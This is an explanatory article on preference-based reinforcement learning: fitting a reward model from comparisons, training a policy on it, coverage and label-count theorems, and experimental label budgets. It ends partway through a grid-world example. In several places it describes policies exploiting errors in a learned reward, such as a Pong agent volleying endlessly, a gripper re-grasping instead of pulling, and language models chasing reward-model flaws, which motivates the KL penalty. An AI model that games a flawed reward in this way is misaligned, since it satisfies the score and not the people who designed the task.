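# Learning a Reward Model First and a Policy Second: Data Needs and Mismatch in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning

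## What the two stages are and how they run

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. The reward is easy to write down for a board game, but not for many practical tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a robot scrambling an egg. A designer would need a formula that turns sensor readings into a measure of how well the scrambling is going, and a rough formula often produces behaviour that scores highly but isn't what the designer wanted.

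In preference-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns from many human judgements about which of two pieces of behaviour is better, instead of from a hand-written reward. The person judging does not have to be able to demonstrate the task. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, in less than an hour.

Most preference-based reinforcement learning methods work in two stages. The first stage uses the comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that scores each state and action. The second stage trains a policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, to score well on that model.

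### An arm that opens a drawer

In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm to open a drawer, a task that illustrates the basic terms. A state is the situation at one moment, which here means where the gripper is, whether it is open and how far out the drawer has come. The arm has only a camera image of this. An action is one command, here to move the gripper by at most 2 cm and to open or close it. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the full record of states and actions in one attempt, which lasts 50 actions of about a second each. A segment is a short run of consecutive steps from a trajectory, such as the moment when the gripper closes on the handle.

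The method assumes that the person's judgements are based on a true reward r(s, a) for each state s and action a. Nobody can observe this reward in practice, so researchers often run experiments that replace the person with a program that has access to a known reward, then check the final policy against that reward. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The goal is a policy with a high expected return.

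A policy's visitation distribution describes how often the policy reaches each state and action. An untrained policy waves the gripper about in mid-air and almost never holds the handle, while a good one may spend half of every attempt holding it. Visitation and return are closely linked. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, write the link for a policy that starts from one given state and action. Averaged over starting points, it becomes

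$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\,r(s,a),$$

where J(π) is the expected return and d^π(s, a) is the expected number of visits to that state and action, with later visits discounted. The identity holds for a learned reward as well as for the true one. An error in the learned reward therefore distorts the estimated return of a policy in proportion to how often that policy runs into it.

### Stage one: from comparisons to a reward model

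In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, a person watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and then picked one, called it a tie, or declined to compare them. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer. The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

An answer says which segment is better but puts no number on any step, so the fitting needs an assumption that connects rewards to answers. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. Add up the predicted rewards over segment A and call the sum R̂(A), and do the same for segment B. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is then

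$$\hat P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)}+e^{\hat R(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(A)-\hat R(B))}}.$$

The preference probability depends only on the difference between the sums, much as one chess player's chance of beating another depends on the difference between their Elo ratings.

Suppose that in segment A the gripper reaches the handle and pulls, and the current reward model scores its three steps 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, a total of 1.5. In segment B the gripper hovers beside the handle, with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, a total of 0.5. The difference is 1.0, so the predicted probability that the person prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73.

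The cross-entropy loss compares this prediction with the actual answer. With y = 1 for an answer of A and y = 0 for B,

$$\text{loss}=-\,y\ln\hat P(A\succ B)-(1-y)\ln\hat P(B\succ A).$$

The loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, if the person picks A, and −ln 0.27, about 1.31, if they pick B. A tie counts as y = 0.5 and gives a loss of 0.81. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over all the comparisons collected, so stage one is an ordinary classification problem.

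When the answer is A, raising any one of A's three scores by a small amount lowers the loss by about 0.27 times that amount, so the pull on the handle gets no more credit than the idle step before it. Only further comparisons, in which these steps appear alongside different ones, can separate their scores.

Christiano and colleagues modified the formula to assume that one answer in ten is random, because people make mistakes at a roughly constant rate even when the better clip is obvious. In the example, this changes the prediction from 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or about 0.71. It also caps the loss from a single wrong label at −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, however far apart the two sums are. Others have not always kept this modification.

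### Stage two: from the reward model to a policy

The rest is conventional reinforcement learning, with the model's scores in place of rewards. Many of the algorithms also train a second function, the critic, which estimates the future return from each state and action. Suppose the gripper touches the handle, the reward model scores that step 0.8, the critic estimates the next state's value at 4, and γ is 0.9. The critic's target for this step is then 0.8 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.4. If its current estimate is lower, training raises the estimate and shifts the policy towards the action. Many thousands of these updates raise the predicted return.

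Any errors in the scores carry over into those targets. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, describe prediction errors that spread from the reward function to the critic and then to the policy, with final performance varying widely between runs. Their method is one of several that drop the separate reward model.

### Three forms of the pipeline

The offline form runs each stage once on a fixed dataset, with no new behaviour from the agent and no new labels from the person. In the usual setup, described by An, Lee and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, the dataset combines a small set of labelled comparisons (100 to 500 in their experiments) with a far larger store of recorded behaviour that has neither rewards nor labels. The reward model learns from the small set and then scores every step in the large one. An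 offline reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns from recordings alone, then trains the policy on the scored data.

In the online form, the two stages alternate or run at the same time. In the 2017 system of Christiano and colleagues, three processes ran at once: the policy acted and learned from the current scores, people compared segments of its recent behaviour, and the reward model trained on all the answers so far. When the researchers instead collected every label at the start, the results were poor. On the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. They explained that the distribution of states the policy visited had changed but the labels had not been updated, so the reward model captured only part of the true reward.

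Alternating the two stages complicates training because the reward keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues chose algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, which can handle a changing reward but need many steps in the environment. Algorithms that reuse past experience from a replay buffer need far fewer, but each stored step carries the score that the reward model gave it at the time. Suppose new comparisons lower the model's score for merely touching the handle from 0.8 to 0.2. The correct target for the step above is now 3.8, but the stored score still produces 4.4, so the critic learns from a mixture of old and new rewards.

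*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) solved this by rescoring the whole buffer after every update of the reward model. Rescoring takes some computation but no new labels or robot time. On a task in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk, with 1,400 labels from a program that followed the true reward, the algorithm performed much better with rescoring than without it.

The loop has changed little since. On the real drawer, Wu and colleagues paused after every 10 attempts to collect 20 comparisons and refit the reward model. The policy converged after about 18,200 steps and 720 comparisons. At about a second per step, that is roughly five hours of arm movement. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, replaced the human labeler.

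**Language models with a KL penalty.** Developers of chatbots know the method as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the correspondence: the prompt x is the state, the whole response y is the action, and people compare two responses to the same prompt. The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer puts out a single score. Policy training then maximises

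$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where π_ref is a reference policy, typically the model as it stood before this training. The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's probabilities have moved from the reference, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because a policy free to chase the score alone may exploit errors in the reward model.

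In practice, the reward model normally gives one score at the end of the response, while the penalty applies to each token (a word or piece of a word). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the penalty per token as β times the difference between the token's log-probabilities under the trained policy and the reference. If the trained policy gives a token probability 0.5 where the reference gave 0.25, and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07. The penalties for a hundred such tokens add up to about 7, so the final score has to rise by more than that for the change to increase the total reward.

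Labels for language models may also be offline or online. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls them online if new comparisons can still arrive during training, and offline if not. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment, included both. Its online version trained the reward model once before policy training and 19 more times during it, with three quarters of the additional labels due by the halfway point. Fresh labels mattered for summarising text but made little difference on simpler style tasks, which is some evidence that a single pass can be enough when the policy does not have to change much.

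### Why keep the stages apart

People label behaviour more slowly than an agent produces it, but a reward model trained on a few labels can score a lot of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the environment. They estimated that using a separate reward model reduced the human input needed by roughly three orders of magnitude.

Stage two can also use different policy algorithms. Reward models trained with the same formula and loss have supplied rewards to methods that learn only from fresh experience, to PEBBLE's replay-based method, to offline algorithms and to language-model training. Improvements in any of these can be used without changing stage one.

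A trained reward model can also be reused. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained one model on over a million recordings of robots and people, then used it to train policies online and offline and to pick out useful recordings for imitation. In one online test, a robot arm's success rate rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes. Robometer is only partly preference-based, because its training included labels of how far each task had progressed, and its comparisons came from known outcomes and altered videos rather than fresh human judgements.

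The arrangement has two difficulties. The first is that labels must cover the behaviour that matters. If every comparison shows the gripper approaching the drawer, a reward model that scores only closeness to the handle will predict the labels almost perfectly, but a policy trained on it may stop at the handle and never pull. Hejna and Sadigh say that adequate coverage of both states and actions usually takes thousands of comparisons. (Theorists measure coverage by comparing visitation frequencies.) Even a large number may not be enough, because, as Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *OPRIDE*, common rules for choosing comparisons can use labels to refine the reward in regions irrelevant to the best policy.

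The other difficulty is that the loss minimised in stage one does not account for stage two. How much a reward error adds to the cross-entropy loss depends on how often it affects pairs in the dataset, while its effect on the policy's return depends on how often the policy encounters it. In a single pass, that policy does not yet exist when the fitting ends. A reward model can overrate an odd grip on the handle that appears in two comparisons out of a thousand while barely increasing the loss, and the trained policy may then use that grip in every attempt.

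## What comparisons reveal about the reward and how much coverage they need

Because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two returns, some errors in a reward model never show up in comparisons. Suppose a model scores every step of the drawer task 0.1 too high. Every 50-step attempt then looks better by 5, every difference between attempts stays the same, and the model fits the labels exactly as well as the true reward does. No number of comparisons will expose the error. It is also harmless, because it raises the predicted return of every policy by the same 5 and leaves their order unchanged, as Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, point out for uniform shifts in general. (It would matter if attempts could end early, since a constant bonus per step favours long attempts.)

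Errors about particular steps can do more damage. Let N_A(s, a) be the number of times that segment A visits state s and takes action a. Leaving out the discount,

$$R(A)-R(B)=\sum_{s,a}\big[N_A(s,a)-N_B(s,a)\big]\,r(s,a).$$

Each answer is therefore a noisy measurement of one weighted sum of step rewards. If a state and action occur equally often in both segments, their reward cancels out, so the answer carries no information about it. If two kinds of step always occur together, such as closing the gripper on the handle and then pulling, the answers can determine only their combined reward. A model that scores the grasp 0.5 too high and the pull 0.5 too low will predict every label as well as the true reward would. A policy trained on that model may grasp the handle, let go and grasp it again without pulling.

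Long trajectories make the problem harder. A person who compares two complete drawer attempts gives at most one bit of information about 100 steps. Process supervision gives every step its own reward label, while outcome supervision scores only the whole trajectory. A comparison is coarser than a score because it gives only the likely order of two totals. The number of comparisons a learner needs to attribute these preferences correctly to individual steps depends mostly on coverage.

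### Coverage by step and by trajectory

The theory usually fixes the number of steps in a trajectory, the horizon H, and drops the discount factor. Write μ for the distribution of the recorded behaviour and π for the policy that the data should cover, typically the best one. The per-step concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio, over all steps h, states and actions, between how often π reaches that state and action and how often the data do:

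$$C_{\text{step}}=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}.$$

The per-trajectory coefficient applies the same ratio to complete trajectories τ:

$$C_{\text{traj}}=\max_{\tau}\frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}.$$

If the best policy pulls the handle at step 30 in 80% of its attempts and the recorded arm does so in 4%, the ratio at that point is 20. A coefficient of 1 means the data match the policy exactly. The coefficient is infinite if the policy ever does something that never appears in the data.

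The per-trajectory coefficient is at least as large as the per-step one, as Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) explain in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. The frequency of a state and action is the sum of the frequencies of all the trajectories that pass through it, and a ratio of two sums cannot exceed the largest ratio between corresponding terms. The gap can be very large. Suppose the recorded policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the best policy always takes one particular action. The per-step coefficient is 2 at any horizon. But any one sequence of H actions has probability 2^−H in the data, so the per-trajectory coefficient is 2^H, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 steps.

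A learner that observes the reward at every step usually needs only per-step coverage, because it can check its reward estimates one step at a time. If it learns from comparisons instead, one theorem seems to show that per-step coverage is not enough, but others show that it can be.

### How many labels well-covered trajectories need

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a fixed dataset of n labelled pairs of complete trajectories. Their method fits the reward by maximum likelihood, which for the logistic formula is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss, and then trains the policy with pessimism. With probability at least 1 − δ the regret is at most ε once n reaches about

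$$\frac{C_r^2\,\kappa^2\,\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The theorem leaves a constant unspecified, so the formula shows how the number of labels needed grows, but not the number itself.

The coverage term C_r measures how large a reward's error on the target policy can be relative to its error on the data. It is the largest ratio of two errors over all candidate rewards. The first is the error in predicting the gap between the target policy's return and the average return of a reference set of trajectories, usually the dataset itself. The second is the root-mean-square error in predicting the return gaps between paired trajectories in the data. Zhan and colleagues use gaps throughout because comparisons cannot bound the error in a single return.

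If the reference is one of the two distributions behind the pairs, C_r² is never larger than the per-trajectory coefficient. It can be much smaller when the candidate rewards have a simple form, because an error on one trajectory then shows up on others. If the candidates include every possible function of a trajectory, an error on one trajectory need not show up on any other, and C_r² is as large as the per-trajectory coefficient.

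𝒩 is a bracketing number, roughly a count of how many distinguishable preference models the candidate rewards produce. For rewards that are linear in d features, its logarithm grows about in proportion to d, so doubling the features requires about twice as many labels. Raising the confidence level requires few extra labels because δ appears only inside the logarithm, but halving the permitted regret quadruples the number required.

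That leaves κ, the inverse of the smallest slope of the preference curve over the possible differences in return. For the logistic curve, with returns that span a range R,

$$\kappa=e^{R}+2+e^{-R}.$$

This factor is about 5.1 when returns span 1 and about 150 when they span 5. The bound depends on its square, so the wider range multiplies the number of labels in the bound by nearly 900.

The flat ends of the curve explain the increase. Raising the gap between two trajectories from 0 to 1 moves the preference probability from 0.50 to 0.73, and about fifty answers on the same pair are enough to distinguish the two gap sizes with 95% reliability. Raising the gap from 4 to 5 moves the probability only from 0.982 to 0.993, and distinguishing these sizes takes about a thousand answers because the better trajectory wins almost every time in both cases. Lopsided pairs therefore confirm which trajectory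 is better but provide little information about the size of the gap. κ is a worst case over the whole range, so a dataset of closely matched pairs should need fewer labels than the formula suggests. Still, Jia and colleagues regard the exponential dependence on the range as a property of the Bradley-Terry model itself, and it recurs across the theoretical literature.

If every step can earn up to 1, the range grows with the horizon and κ grows exponentially with it. Zhan and colleagues offer one way to avoid this by comparing actions instead of trajectories. The person sees a single state and two possible actions, and picks the one that would lead to more reward if the agent acted optimally afterwards. Single actions usually differ far less in value than whole trajectories do, so κ can stay moderate. The data then have to cover the states that the best policy visits and the actions available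 there, but not whole trajectories. However, the person has to foresee the best continuation from each action, which is hard when, for example, a gripper is only halfway to a handle.

An earlier theorem by Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao, also from 2023, covers rewards that are linear in d features φ(τ) of the trajectory. Zhan and colleagues give its coverage coefficient as

$$C_{\text{lin}}=\big\|\,\mathbb E_{\pi}[\phi]-\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[\phi]\,\big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}},$$

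where Σ is the average outer product of the feature differences between paired trajectories. The coefficient is large when the policy differs from the reference in a direction along which the compared pairs hardly differ. With visit counts as the features, this is the weighted sum from the start of the section: comparisons determine the reward only in directions where the visit counts of the paired trajectories differ. The number of labels grows with C_lin², with d and with an exponential in the size of the rewards. The newer bound recovers this one up to logarithmic factors and extends to neural networks and other general reward models.

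The main theorem assumes that the environment's dynamics are known and that the true reward is among the candidates. When the learner must also estimate the dynamics, Zhan and colleagues add a second error term. Per-step coverage is enough to control this term, so the need to cover whole trajectories comes entirely from the preference labels.

They also show that the growth with C_traj is unavoidable when the reward can be any function of the trajectory. In their hard case, the data contain two trajectories. One appears with probability 1/C, and its return is either slightly above or slightly below the other's. A pair is informative only if it contains both trajectories, which happens in about 2% of pairs when C is 100. The regret cannot shrink faster than about √(C/n), the same rate as in the guarantee.

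### Two sequences that look alike in every comparison

Most practical reward models sum per-step rewards, so they form a much narrower class than arbitrary functions of a trajectory. Even for this class, Zhan and colleagues prove with a two-step example that per-step coverage is not enough.

An environment has one state and two actions, a and b. The data contain only the sequences (a, b) and (b, a), each half the time. Either a earns 1 every time the agent takes it and b earns nothing, or the reverse.

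| Sequence | Share of the data | Return if a earns 1 | Return if b earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| (b, a) | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| (a, a) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (b, b) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Every comparison in the dataset is between two sequences with a return of 1, so the person is equally likely to choose either one. The labels therefore have the same distribution in both worlds, and even a million of them can't show whether (a, a) is the best sequence or the worst. Each recorded sequence contains one a and one b, so the difference in visit counts is always zero.

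Coverage looks excellent by the per-step measure. Action a appears in half the data at step one and half at step two, so the per-step coefficient for (a, a) is 2. But the per-trajectory coefficient is infinite, because (a, a) never appears in the data.

The learner can only guess which world it is in. For any policy it chooses, its regrets in the two worlds add up to 2, so in at least one of them its regret is at least 1, half of the best possible return. One reward label on a single step would have been enough to identify the world. Zhan and colleagues describe this as the first theoretical separation between offline learning from preferences and ordinary offline reinforcement learning. The theorem extends the example to any horizon of two steps or more and to any per-step coefficient above 1, though the unavoidable regret shrinks as the coefficient approaches 1.

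### When per-step coverage is enough

Three years later, Ren and Xie proved what looks like the opposite. They too study pairs of complete trajectories with Bradley-Terry labels and a reward that adds up over steps. Each step earns between 0 and 1, so returns lie between 0 and H. Their method, a pessimistic one, reaches a regret whose leading part is

$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{step}}}{n}},$$

times a factor that depends on the preference model. Only the best policy needs coverage. The theorem assumes that the candidate rewards include the true one and that the critic can represent the values that arise during training. In the coin-flipping example with 50 steps, the coefficient in this bound is 2 where a per-trajectory bound could have 10¹⁵.

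Ren and Xie show that the rate is the best possible for a related kind of feedback, in which each trajectory receives a noisy score whose average is its return. Their hard case is a chain of H steps with two actions at each step. The better action earns (1 + Δ)/2 and the worse one earns (1 − Δ)/2, and the policy that collected the data picks between them with equal probability. The score is H with probability equal to the return divided by H, and 0 otherwise.

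Switching one step from the worse action to the better raises the chance of a high score by only Δ/H. Detecting a shift that small takes on the order of (H/Δ)² labels. A learner that gets a fixed fraction of the steps wrong loses about HΔ, so a regret of ε requires it to detect differences of about Δ = ε/H. Substituting gives

$$n\;\approx\;\frac{H^4}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The dynamics are trivial here and the per-step coefficient is 2, so the extra data is needed purely because H rewards are combined into one number. When every step has its own reward label, the known minimum amount of data is of order H³/ε². Replacing step labels with a trajectory score therefore increases the data requirement by a factor of H. Ren and Xie prove the lower bound for scores only, and exactly how much data comparisons require is still an open question.

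### What a longer task costs

Doubling the horizon multiplies H⁴ by 16, so a 100-step task needs 16 times as many scored trajectories as a 50-step task to reach the same regret. This somewhat overstates the added difficulty, because the maximum return also doubles. If the permitted regret doubles too, so that the policy loses the same fraction of the maximum return, the longer task needs only four times as many trajectories.

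With comparisons, the preference factor also changes with the number of steps, and it can dominate. It depends on how sharply the person's choices respond to a gap in return. At the sensitivity in the formula used so far, where a gap of 1 gives a probability of 0.73, the factor multiplies the number of labels by roughly 2κ. Going from 5 steps to 10 raises κ from 150 to about 22,000. Combined with the 16-fold increase from H⁴, this raises the leading term of the bound on n about 2,300-fold.

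That calculation assumes that people are as sensitive to one unit of reward when judging long attempts as when judging short ones, but they may well judge longer attempts more coarsely. Suppose their sensitivity halves when the horizon doubles, so that the best and worst attempts are no easier to tell apart than before. The exponential growth disappears, but each unit of reward now affects the answers less, and the bound rises about 64-fold.

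These figures come from an upper bound, and a better method or proof might lower them. They suggest one advantage of the one- or two-second clips that Christiano and colleagues showed to their contractors. A short clip limits both the number of steps that share an answer and the range of returns. However, both theorems deal with complete trajectories, so neither covers clips.

### Why the two results are compatible

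In the two-step counterexample, the reward adds up over steps and the per-step coefficient is 2. Ren and Xie's theorem seems to guarantee success under these conditions, but the two results differ in an assumption about where the data came from.

Ren and Xie assume that a single Markov policy produced the recordings. A Markov policy chooses each action based only on the current state and step, not on earlier actions. No Markov policy could produce the pattern in the counterexample, where the second action is always the opposite of the first although the state is the same in both cases. A Markov policy that took each action half the time at each step would produce all four sequences equally often, including (a, a) and (b, b).

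With those extra sequences, comparisons can reveal which action is rewarded. The person would prefer (a, a) to (b, b) with probability 0.88 if a is rewarded and 0.12 if b is. Five eighths of randomly drawn pairs would have unequal returns, and about 40 labels would identify the rewarded action 99 times in 100.

The proof makes the role of the assumption visible. Let G(τ) be the total error of a learned reward on a trajectory, that is, its predicted return minus the true one. Ren and Xie rely on a change-of-measure inequality, which converts error on the data into error under another policy:

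$$\big(\mathbb E_{\pi}[G]-\mathbb E_{\mu}[G]\big)^2\;\le\;H\,C_{\text{step}}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\mu}(G).$$

The left side is the squared error in comparing the policy π with the data. The right side contains the variance of the error on the data, which comparisons can control because adding the same constant to the error everywhere does not change its variance.

The two-step example can be used to test the inequality. Let the error be +1 for every a and −1 for every b, which is the difference between the two worlds. On the recorded sequences (a, b) and (b, a), the total error is always 0, so the right side is 0. On (a, a) the total is 2, so the left side is 4 and the inequality fails. With independent coin flips, the total error is 2, 0, 0 or −2, with a variance of 2. The right side becomes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and the inequality holds.

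Jia and colleagues introduced an earlier version of this inequality, and their proof shows exactly where memory would spoil it. The worry is cancellation: a reward model may be far too generous before some state and far too harsh after it, and still get every total right. Under a Markov policy, once the state at step h is given, what happens afterwards is independent of what happened before. The variances therefore add:

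$$\mathrm{Var}(G\mid s_h)=\mathrm{Var}(G_{\text{before}}\mid s_h)+\mathrm{Var}(G_{\text{after}}\mid s_h).$$

Varying errors in the first part can't always be cancelled exactly by errors in the second. If the total error on the data is small, the error in each part must therefore be nearly constant at every state that the data visit often. States where this fails are rare in the data, and π visits them at most C_step times as often, so they are also rare under π. The errors add up over H steps rather than multiplying, which avoids the exponential growth of the per-trajectory coefficient. In the counterexample, an error of +1 at the first step is always followed by an error of −1 at the second, which independence rules out.

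Jia and colleagues also define policies as Markov and draw their data from one, which supports this reading, though it remains an inference from the papers' assumptions. Their theorem for comparisons is closer to everyday practice than Ren and Xie's because it covers the plain two-stage method, with one fitted reward model and no pessimism. But it requires the data to cover both the best policy and the policy that training produces. Nobody knows the trained policy when the labels are collected, so in effect a safe dataset has to cover every policy that training might produce.

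If the state in the counterexample also records the first action, the recorded policy is Markov, but the theorem still gives no guarantee. The data never contain action a in the state "has already taken a", so the per-step coefficient is infinite.

Language models are in this position when each token counts as an action. The state is all the text so far, and as Jia and colleagues note, the last state then contains the whole trajectory, so the two coefficients are essentially the same. The favourable results help in tasks where many histories lead to the same state. For example, a robot arm can reach the same grip on the handle by many approaches, and comparisons involving any of them can help estimate the reward for the pull.

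Recordings pooled from different policies also need care. If one operator always does a and then b, and another always does b and then a, each follows a Markov policy, but their combined recordings are exactly the data of the counterexample. Replay buffers and demonstration sets usually mix many policies in this way, so good per-step coverage alone does not guarantee much about them. Ren and Xie's method itself returns a policy that picks one of several policies at the start of an episode and follows it throughout, so recordings of that policy would generally break their own assumption. Some randomness in individual actions during recording would help, since it produces the missing combinations.

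### When every step has to succeed

The favourable results also require the return to be the sum of the step rewards. Ren and Xie consider tasks in which an attempt succeeds only if every step succeeds, so the outcome is the product of the step rewards. In their example, which resembles a combination lock, one of two actions is correct at each of H steps, the recorded policy chooses by coin flip, and the label is 1 only if the whole sequence is right.

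The recorded policy is Markov and the per-step coefficient is 2, but the learner still needs exponentially many trajectories. With n of them, its expected regret in the worst case is at least

$$\tfrac14\big(1-n\,2^{\,1-H}\big).$$

Learning a policy that earns within 1/8 of the best policy's reward of 1 takes more than 2^(H−2) trajectories, or about 260,000 for 20 steps and about 3 × 10¹⁴ for 50. Almost every label is 0, and a correct action affects the label only if all the other actions are correct too. When rewards add up, each correct action raises the average score a little regardless of the other actions.

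The theorem concerns success labels, but comparisons based strictly on success would work no better, since nearly every pair would consist of two failures. People often judge partial progress as well. They can see that one failed attempt got the gripper onto the handle while the other never came close, and preferring the first restores some of the missing information. The labels then measure progress as the person perceives it, rather than success, and that is what the reward model learns. Ren and Xie identify intermediate cases that stay manageable, provided that differences between step rewards still show up clearly in the combined outcome.

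Collecting new trajectories during training removes some of these obstacles. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an online method whose data needs grow as H³/ε² when returns lie between 0 and 1, and extend it to comparisons. Their bound depends on the environment's coverability instead of the coverage of a given dataset. Coverability is the smallest per-step coverage coefficient that any single data distribution could achieve against all policies at once.

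They also describe a two-step task, with additive rewards and known dynamics, where learning from outcomes takes a number of samples exponential in the number of reward features d. With a reward label at each step, about d²/ε² samples would be enough. A short horizon therefore doesn't guarantee that outcome labels will be enough.

Chen and colleagues also warn that an online learner that first fits a reward model to the outcomes, and then explores according to that model, can get stuck in a region where new trajectories never correct the model's mistakes. In the worst case, no amount of data is enough. Their method avoids this problem by choosing the reward model and the value estimates together.

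## How many labels experiments have used and how methods make them go further

The theorems give only rates of growth, so actual label counts have to come from experiments. Published experiments in simulated control have used between a few dozen and about two thousand comparisons.

Christiano and colleagues asked people 700 questions for each simulated robotics task. They repeated the training with 350, 700 and 1,400 scripted labels, which come from a program that knows the true reward. Offline studies commonly use 2,000 pairs, as Yang and colleagues did in their work on reward-free representations. Others use far fewer. *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) used only the first 100 labels of a 2,000-label dataset, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) used 60 in addition to a warm-up set. *Models of human preference for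 learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a detailed account of collecting labels from people.

| Study | Task | Labels | Labeller | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Human | Learned most of the study's benchmark tasks |
| Christiano and colleagues | Backflip | 900 | Human | Repeated backflips |
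| Lee and colleagues | Four-legged walking | 1,400 | Scripted | Much better with rescored experience than without |
| Knox and colleagues | Delivery van on a grid | 1,812 | Human | Near-optimal policy |
| Liu and colleagues | Six locomotion datasets | 100 | Human | Average score 64.4 or 66.7, depending on the policy algorithm (64.5 or 77.9 with 2,000 labels) |
| Liu and colleagues | Six robot-hand datasets | 100 | Scripted | Average score 61.8 or 71.4 (63.0 or 70.1 with 2,000 labels) |
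| Wu and colleagues | Real drawer | 720 | Vision-language model | Policy converged |
| Yang and colleagues | 16 locomotion and navigation tasks | 2,000 | Scripted | Above 900 out of 1,000 on seven tasks |
| Zhou and Biyik | 12 control datasets | 60 plus warm-up | Scripted | Equal to or slightly below policies trained on the true reward |

The table doesn't reliably show which method needs the fewest labels. With 2,000 labels each, one of the two-stage methods that Yang and colleagues tested had an average score of 254 on four walking tasks, while their own method, which has no separate reward model, averaged 763. When they reduced the labeled pairs for their method from 2,000 to 200, its score fell by only about 10% on a set of quadruped tasks.

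Some of the lowest label counts also come from a benchmark that may be a poor test of learned rewards. Liu and colleagues and Zhou and Biyik both used D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour with known rewards. Offline algorithms stay close to the recordings, and on D4RL they can do well even with a bad reward, a problem known as the survival instinct. Yang and colleagues mostly avoided D4RL for this reason. In Liu and colleagues' locomotion tests, one algorithm averaged 63.6 with 20 labels, 64.4 with 100 and 64.5 with 2,000. This could mean 20 labels are nearly enough, or that the reward hardly matters in those tests.

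The labels did matter with their other algorithm. On a dataset of mixed-quality hopping by a one-legged robot, the policy scored 94.3 with 2,000 labels and 55.9 with the 100-label method.

### What scripted labels leave out

At three to five seconds an answer, 700 comparisons take a person between 35 and 58 minutes. That speed depends on short clips. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier studies that showed whole trajectories, but used less than ten times as much human time. In scripted experiments, a program gives the labels and answers equally fast whatever the segment length. In scripted tests on 30 small tasks, Knox and colleagues found that longer segments tended to give better policies for the same number of labels, though a person would have needed longer to watch them.

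People also need instructions, and some misunderstand them. Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people, taught them the task through practice episodes and showed each of them 40 to 50 pairs. They then dropped 58 people who did poorly on a comprehension test and another 35 who had at some point preferred a collision to no collision. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 usable answers, out of the roughly 6,000 or 7,000 pairs shown in total. The study cost $2,145, or about $1.18 per answer kept. The label count in a scripted experiment would not reflect the discarded answers or this cost.

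A more serious difference is that scripted labels usually follow the formula used to fit the reward model. Zhou and Biyik drew theirs from the Bradley-Terry model itself. But people may judge a clip by something other than the reward earned within it. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is about to crash, and in the other, it scrapes the wall and escapes. The first car has lost nothing so far, so its clip ranks higher under the summed-reward formula, though most people would presumably choose the second.

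Their data support this. Giving each answer a 50% probability yields a cross-entropy loss of 0.69. The summed-reward formula lowered the loss to 0.62, and a formula that also counted the prospects at the start and end of each segment lowered it to 0.57. When the researchers fitted the weights freely, the prospects at the end counted almost as much as the reward collected on the way.

Different people may also want different things. When Zhou and Biyik switched from scripted labels to crowd-sourced ones, none of the methods they tested predicted people's answers well. They attributed this to the mix of preferences. But on some tasks, Christiano and colleagues got better policies from human labels than from the true reward, perhaps because people gave more credit for partial progress.

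### A reward model that never learned what a move costs

A large number of human labels can still miss something basic. In Knox and colleagues' task, a delivery van drives around a 10-by-10 grid. The reward is 50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and either one ends the episode. An ordinary move gives −1, or −2 on brick. Roadblocks lower a move's reward further, and a coin can at best bring it up to zero.

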